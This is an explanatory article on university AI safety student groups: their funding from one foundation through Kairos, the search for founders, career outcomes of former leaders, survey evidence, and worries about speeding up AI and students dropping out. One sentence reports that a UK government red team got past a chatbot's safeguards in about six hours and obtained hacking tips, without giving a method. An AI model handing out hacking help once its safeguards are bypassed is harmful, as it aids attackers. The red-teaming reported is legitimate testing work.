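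Open Philanthropy had usually paid organizers a lump sum. Under Pathfinder, a group with no legal entity of its own gets a payment card with a spending limit from BERI, a nonprofit that handles the money. This spares students some trouble with their taxes and makes misspending less likely.

By autumn 2025, Kairos said that Pathfinder had helped the network of groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100 and had given out more than $1.4 million. In 2026, Pathfinder was supporting over 100 organizers a semester, up from 15. Much of that increase may be because the earlier program offered only mentoring, while Pathfinder also provides the funding that Open Philanthropy used to give groups directly.

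Kairos (2026) then announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The money is for all its programs, including SPAR, career workshops and a planned incubator for new organizations, and Kairos did not say how much would go to university groups. A tenth of it would be $2.5 million a year, close to what the old fellowship had spent on all its groups, including the EA clubs.

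Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who would each look after several groups, to start groups at more leading universities and to support more student-run events. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time of the announcement, and hoped to have 18 by the end of the year. It was advertising for a head of groups to support the undergraduates, who are still unpaid. The salary was $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

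One commenter warned that Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once. Another asked whether better safety research might help AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that safety has so few researchers that training one for each person who ends up making AI more powerful would still be worthwhile. The questioner was not convinced, arguing that if companies can easily hire people to make AI more powerful but are short of safety researchers, training more safety researchers might remove the obstacle that slows the companies down. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about which kind of researcher is the bottleneck.

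### Searching for founders

Kairos also pays for a search for students who might start new groups. Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog announced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative on July 16 in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026). Both had founded groups, Rodskog's at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States, and estimated that the universities in the top 30 that have no group enroll about 200,000 students in total.

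Chin and Rodskog think founders are rare because a student must have learned about AI safety without a local group, know that programs such as Pathfinder exist, and be willing to start a group. Founders also become known on campus as "the AI safety person" and give up a lot of time, often with no one to share the work, and the most suitable students tend to be busy already.

The initiative therefore looks for potential founders directly. Chin and Rodskog search LinkedIn, Reddit and online AI safety communities, and ask people to recommend students even if the chance of success is low. In a 20-minute call, they judge whether the student cares about the problem, knows enough about it, takes initiative and has time. If a student seems promising, they help them find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, they may do some of the organizing themselves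 or send volunteers from other groups.

A shortage of founders is probably only part of the problem. The list of 36 universities that Chin and Rodskog most want to reach includes the University of Southern California, where students started a group in autumn 2022, and New York University, where the Anchorage Daily News reported one in 2023. Unless the list is wrong, both groups have closed. The search for founders may have to continue indefinitely unless new groups also learn to replace their leaders.

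### One foundation's influence

Critics object that Open Philanthropy's money has shaped what students worry about. "The conversation is just hijacked," Timnit Gebru told the Anchorage Daily News in 2023. She and other critics were concerned about existing harms, including racist mortgage algorithms and AI models that use artists' work without paying them. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, said that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. Students who accept free books, paid travel and shared offices can end up surrounded by people who already agree about AI.

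Open Philanthropy selected for agreement with its goals. Zabel wrote in 2022 that it would fund useful work whatever the motive, but that organizers who were "emotionally bought into the same goals" tended to do better in the long run. Zabel also hoped to avoid funding people who only pretended to share those goals. This fellowship probably would not have funded a student who wanted to start a club about biased algorithms.

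Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the newspaper that problems such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that they and the larger risks both come from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. But a mortgage algorithm can do exactly what a bank intended and still be unfair. Levine also said the larger risks had needed the foundation's attention partly because others dismissed them as speculative. That is a good reason for a donor to choose a subject, but it doesn't address the worry about influence.

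Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. Even Paul Edwards, the Stanford critic of AI safety's online forums, had accepted Open Philanthropy's money. He and his colleague Steve Luby received more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which sponsors a student group. Luby seems to have found the arguments about AI persuasive, while Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat. A grant evidently doesn't force anyone to agree with the donor, although an established academic can disagree more safely than a student looking for a first job.

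The end of undergraduate pay was a rough test of the objection. Kairos reported many more groups by autumn 2025, when their number should have fallen if students had taken part mainly for the wages. The growth doesn't prove that money has no influence, because food, events and mentoring were still free and AI was constantly in the news. But it does suggest that most students' worry about AI did not come from wages. The Harvard team and Stanford's plans for a separate group also came before the fellowship.

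The groups' dependence on one donor, Open Philanthropy, is harder to dispute. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a summary of US tax filings, shows that three funders gave CBAI $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024. About $1.1 million came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and the rest came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many donors. Open Philanthropy's known grants to CBAI total far more than $1.1 million, so it probably supplied much of the foundation's share as well.

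Since the handover to Kairos, students apply to a different organization, but the money still comes from the same foundation. In 2026 Kairos thanked Bergal and Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Chin and Rodskog's search in turn depends on Kairos. A change of mind at Coefficient Giving could therefore affect nearly every group at once. This happened on a small scale in December 2024, when undergraduates across the fellowship had three weeks' notice that new applicants would no longer get paid.

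## Where founders and leaders went, and what the groups can claim

Most of the founders and leaders whose later careers can be traced were still working on AI safety at last report. They have gone to AI companies, a government institute, nonprofits and the foundation that pays for the groups. At least two have left the field.

| Person | Part in the groups | Latest known work | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
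| Alexander Davies | Founder, Harvard | Head of red teaming, UK AI Security Institute | May 2026 |
| Gabriel Wu | Director, Harvard | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | August 2026 |
| Sam Marks | Ran the first large introductory fellowship, Harvard and MIT | Safety researcher, Anthropic | April 2025 |
| Nikola Jurković | Deputy director, Harvard | Technical staff, METR | March 2026 |
| Parv Mahajan | Organizer, Georgia Tech | Chief of staff, METR | July 2026 |
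| Max Nadeau | Deputy director, Harvard | Technical AI safety grants, Coefficient Giving | March 2026 |
| Trevor Levin | Helped start the Harvard group | AI governance and policy, Coefficient Giving | March 2026 |
| Nick Marsh | Co-founder, Oxford | AI Futures Project | About spring 2025 |
| Gabriel Mukobi | Founder, Stanford | Research fellow at RAND, about to start a doctorate | 2024 |
| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Helped set up the Harvard and MIT programs | Democracy work, Civitech | August 2026 |
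| Naomi Bashkansky | Director of technical programs, Harvard | Brain-computer interfaces, Conduit | August 2026 |

Nine out of eleven probably overstates the share of leaders who stay in AI safety. AI safety organizations publish staff lists and often write about former student organizers, but there is seldom a public page about a leader who takes an ordinary software job. Three of the entries are also more than a year old.

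### Testers, researchers and grantmakers

Davies went into government, at the UK AI Security Institute, where his red team simulates attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses. In 2026 the team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies was also studying for a doctorate at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, a program that trains newcomers in AI safety research.

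Of the three Harvard leaders from the class of 2025, Wu and Bashkansky went to OpenAI, and Jurković went to METR, where he works on running tests, modeling threats and forecasting. MATS still listed Wu as an alignment researcher at OpenAI in August 2026. Mahajan joined METR after a research fellowship, and Michael Chen, who had counted the first groups in 2022, joined after working as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe. By about the end of 2025, Chen was helping AI companies design their safety policies while studying part-time for an Oxford doctorate.

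Nadeau and Levin, who helped start the Harvard group, now work for its main funder, Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) identifies both as staff. Its author, Asya Bergal, presented the organizer fellowship in 2022, and her team funds student groups. Nadeau and Levin work on research grants and policy rather than on her team, but Levin's endorsement of the essay's argument for recruiting more people still comes from a former organizer and a colleague.

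Mukobi, of the Stanford group, had moved by 2024 to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, where he worked on testing language models and preventing their misuse. He was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley.

Mukobi's plan assumed that people who went into the field would come back to help the next students, and some have. *News*, the event diary of Columbia University's group, CAIAC, lists Marks as a speaker at a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups ran in April 2025. Nadeau, Jurković and Jeyapragasan spoke at another event for student groups that August.

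### Two who left

Jeyapragasan spent years building the AI safety field before leaving it. Stanford EA credits him and other members with starting several organizations, including MATS. In August 2025 he was still with CBAI, the nonprofit behind the Harvard and MIT groups, and a year later he was working on strengthening democracy at Civitech.

Bashkansky left OpenAI's safety and alignment team after about 18 months to become a founding researcher at Conduit, a start-up trying to turn thoughts into text. She wrote in her announcement that within a couple of years people would mainly talk to AI with their thoughts, according to CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. She also thinks the company's technology could be worth more than a trillion dollars.

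Bashkansky argues that the technology would let AI empower people instead of replacing them, so she may see the new job as a continuation of the old one, though it is not AI safety in the usual sense. She may well believe she is still following the advice she gave Wu as a student, to do work that mattered.

A count of placements needs a date, because both of these people would have counted as successes for the groups in the summer of 2025, but neither would a year later.

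### The 2023 survey

Chin and Rodskog, who are looking for students to found new groups, write that university groups were "the single most common career influence" in a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. The survey was Open Philanthropy's own, and Bergal published its main results in March 2026.

Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path. A university group appeared on 82 lists, or 25%. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours came next with 20%, followed by EA conferences with 12% and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, with 11%.

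University groups' first place depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, because it put all the groups into one category but gave each writer a separate one. Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander got 101 mentions between them. Some respondents must have named more than one of these writers, so fewer than 101 people mentioned them, but a single "reading something" category might have come close to the total for university groups or even exceeded it.

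Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that recruit people into the field, which are likely to know people who came in through such programs. Respondents also knew that a funder of university groups was asking. Their answers mostly cover events between 2020 and 2022.

Harvard's AI safety team started in spring 2022 and most of the others came later, so most of the 82 people were probably thinking of an EA club. The survey is decent evidence that a student club can change someone's career, but it provides little evidence about whether AI safety clubs do this as well as the EA clubs did.

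The finding that 25% of a sample named a club of some kind also reveals little about the average group. In 2020, the foundation ran an earlier, invitation-only survey of about 200 people, most of them interested in the long-run future. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* shows that groups at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 44% of the credit that respondents gave to 66 groups. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisors knew, which may have favored those universities. Even so, the 25% figure is no reason to expect a new club at a less famous university to match Harvard's results.

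### Fifteen placements at Georgia Tech

In July 2026, the organizers of Georgia Tech's AI safety group reported that more than 15 members had found places since their previous review. They called the year an outlier.

The total includes full-time jobs and paid fellowships, which may last only a few months. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* lists destinations including METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a think tank), and projects at SPAR, Kairos's research program. The organizers don't say how many of the 15 had permanent jobs.

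They accepted about 80 people into their introductory fellowships in the autumn and 89 in the spring. Fifteen is about 9% of that total, which would be impressive for a volunteer-run club. That figure is only a rough estimate, because some of the 15 probably joined in earlier years, as Mahajan had, and some of this year's students will find jobs later.

The organizers mainly advise spending time on a few very motivated people instead of trying to interest everyone. They think a student needs frequent contact with someone in the field before changing career, so the leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers. The organizers also recommend sending promising members to workshops, referring them to jobs and telling them they could do more than they think.

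They also care a surprising amount about professionalism. Their members could be applying to prestigious employers, and a typo on a poster or a dinner that doesn't arrive can put a student off. They want to spend more of their talks and course on why AI safety matters and less on technical papers, which audiences found hard to follow. In 2022, by contrast, Harvard's organizers led with the technical problems.

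The group has not worked out what students should do after the course. The organizers asked graduates to pick mentors from SPAR's list, propose ideas and try them out for a week or two. They also offered to help graduates approach outside mentors. None of the students went on to pursue a project independently. The organizers wonder whether this is a problem, since people who need that much pushing may not get far in research. But it suggests that the group is better at finding potential researchers than at training them.

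### Kairos's 80 people

Kairos reported a larger number in 2026, saying that around 80 people had gone into full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Its staff gave participant records to an AI agent, which searched for people who now had such jobs. Staff then checked each person by hand and counted only those at organizations they considered committed to AI safety.

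This definition is stricter than Georgia Tech's, and Kairos calls the resulting count conservative. But the count covers all of Kairos's programs, not just Pathfinder, the one for university groups. SPAR is much bigger than Pathfinder and takes many people who have never belonged to a group. Some of the 80 were probably student organizers, but Kairos doesn't say how many.

It also doesn't give the total number of participants. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, five times as many as when Kairos took it over. The 80 are therefore likely to be a small minority of all participants, although the newest participants have had little time to find jobs.

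Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start doing useful work, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. These are the people Kairos judges to be roughly the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. It focuses on them because it believes that a few people do most of the good. However, Kairos may judge some people promising because they quickly got good jobs, which would make the estimate too short. Even if the estimate is right for the best people, a typical member of a student group should expect to take longer.

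### What would they have done anyway?

None of these counts has a comparison group. Kairos asked participants about their plans before and after its programs, and noted that many of the 80 had no contact with other AI safety programs. This rules out some other explanations, but news about AI may also have influenced participants. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said recent events in AI had prompted their interest. Some of them would surely have entered the field without Kairos.

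Georgia Tech's organizers report that almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. The group may have helped these students a lot, but it probably didn't have to persuade many of them to care about AI safety.

The personal accounts that Bergal collected also support this. Bergal admits to cherry-picking them, so they are better for understanding how a group can help than for judging how often it does. Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on making it safe until he met the people at Harvard who were. A chance invitation to a retreat in California then led to a teaching job at the research nonprofit Redwood. He had three weeks to prepare for the job, and he stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had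 expected.

Wu gives the group more credit. He was handed *The Precipice* as a first-year student and joined seven to ten people who talked about existential risk each week in a dining hall. Members of the Harvard team later kept reminding him to apply for things. He thinks this made him much more likely to attend the training course that introduced him to researchers in California. He eventually became the team's director.

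Adam Kaufman, a member of the Harvard team, said that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". He got to know Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, at a joint retreat with MIT and now works for him. Catherine Brewer, who was in Oxford's EA group and now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people who already worried about AI made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. That led her to a summer fellowship.

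A group that takes credit for a member's entire career is claiming too much. Most of these people were already curious, and the groups gave them friends, reminders and introductions. A better guess may be that a typical group gets a member into the field six months sooner, which is still useful, especially if powerful AI is coming soon.

The organizers at Georgia Tech could run a better test. They turned away about 164 applicants in autumn 2025 and describe their selection as noisy. In a few years, they could find out how many of the rejected applicants had gone into AI safety and compare them with similar students who got in. An AI agent like the one Kairos used could do most of the searching.

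### Do the groups help to speed up AI?

Students who learn about AI safety also learn about AI, and some may use that knowledge to build more powerful systems. Davies acknowledged in 2022 that the Harvard team might introduce AI to students whose later research led to harmful systems, and wrote that bringing AGI closer would carry "serious risks". The team tried to reduce the danger by aiming its engineering training at students who had already finished an introductory course, where they would have discussed the risks.

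Wu, Marks and Bashkansky all joined safety teams at AI companies, and none of the leaders in the table is known to have taken a job making models more capable. This is somewhat reassuring, though a company can also use good safety research to sell a product sooner.

People who want AI to be safe disagree about whether such jobs are worth taking. One commenter on Bergal's essay hoped few new recruits would end up at AI companies, and called this "a plus not a minus". The commenter thought most of the good came from helping people understand what is at stake, and that most current alignment research was useless. Shlegeris was more positive, telling Bergal that each year's recruiting seemed to leave the world somewhat better off.

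Bergal agrees with Shlegeris overall, but accepts that recruiters can misrepresent ideas, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give power to people who do harm. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms, including those from Sam Bankman-Fried. The essay doesn't explain the reasoning in detail.

The less committed students are probably more of a concern than the leaders, who were the most committed and whose jobs are easy to look up. Nobody has published where the less committed students went, such as those in the 2022 research program at Harvard and MIT who were more excited about AI than worried about safety.

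Kairos's count of 80 can't settle the matter either, because it leaves out anyone whose employer falls short of its standard. It would exclude a former participant who now trains more powerful models. The objection will stand as long as the groups and their funders count only the careers they are pleased with. They could answer it by publishing where everyone who finished a fellowship went, including those who now build AI.

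### Leaving university early

Kairos thinks its best participants are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency. Some drop out of university to start work, which Kairos describes as highly risky. But it treats the faster pace as good news and a reason to support more student groups. Its estimate doesn't include the harm to students who drop out and later regret it.

The case for leaving is that if AI will soon do most research, a student who waits two years for a degree may arrive too late to help. One commenter on Bergal's essay, who expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI's research ability. This argument is awkward for recruiters because it also suggests that many beginners shouldn't bother. Another commenter replied that people don't need five years of research experience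 to contribute, and that AI itself can help newcomers fill gaps in their knowledge.

If progress is slower, a student who has dropped out may have no degree and be in a field that depends heavily on one foundation. Students hear about the urgency from friends and organizers who want them to join, which makes it harder to weigh the decision calmly. Another commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone replied that Kairos had tried to word its decisions so that people better suited to other work would consider that work, without discouraging those who lacked confidence.

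The known cases are less drastic than dropping out with no plan, because all three students had a particular job to go to. Nadeau took one semester off for an internship at Redwood, then went back and graduated. Kaufman had already done a research program there before he took time off from Harvard, and he has worked at Redwood since. OAISI described Marsh as also on leave from his degree. Students who left and found no work would be much less likely to appear in an essay or on a staff page.

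Davies, Wu and Jurković finished their degrees and still got jobs that many members would like. A student with a good offer can usually ask for a leave of absence, which would let them return if the job goes badly or the forecast turns out to be wrong. Organizers who believe time is short should be able to recommend that much caution, particularly to someone who doesn't yet have an offer.
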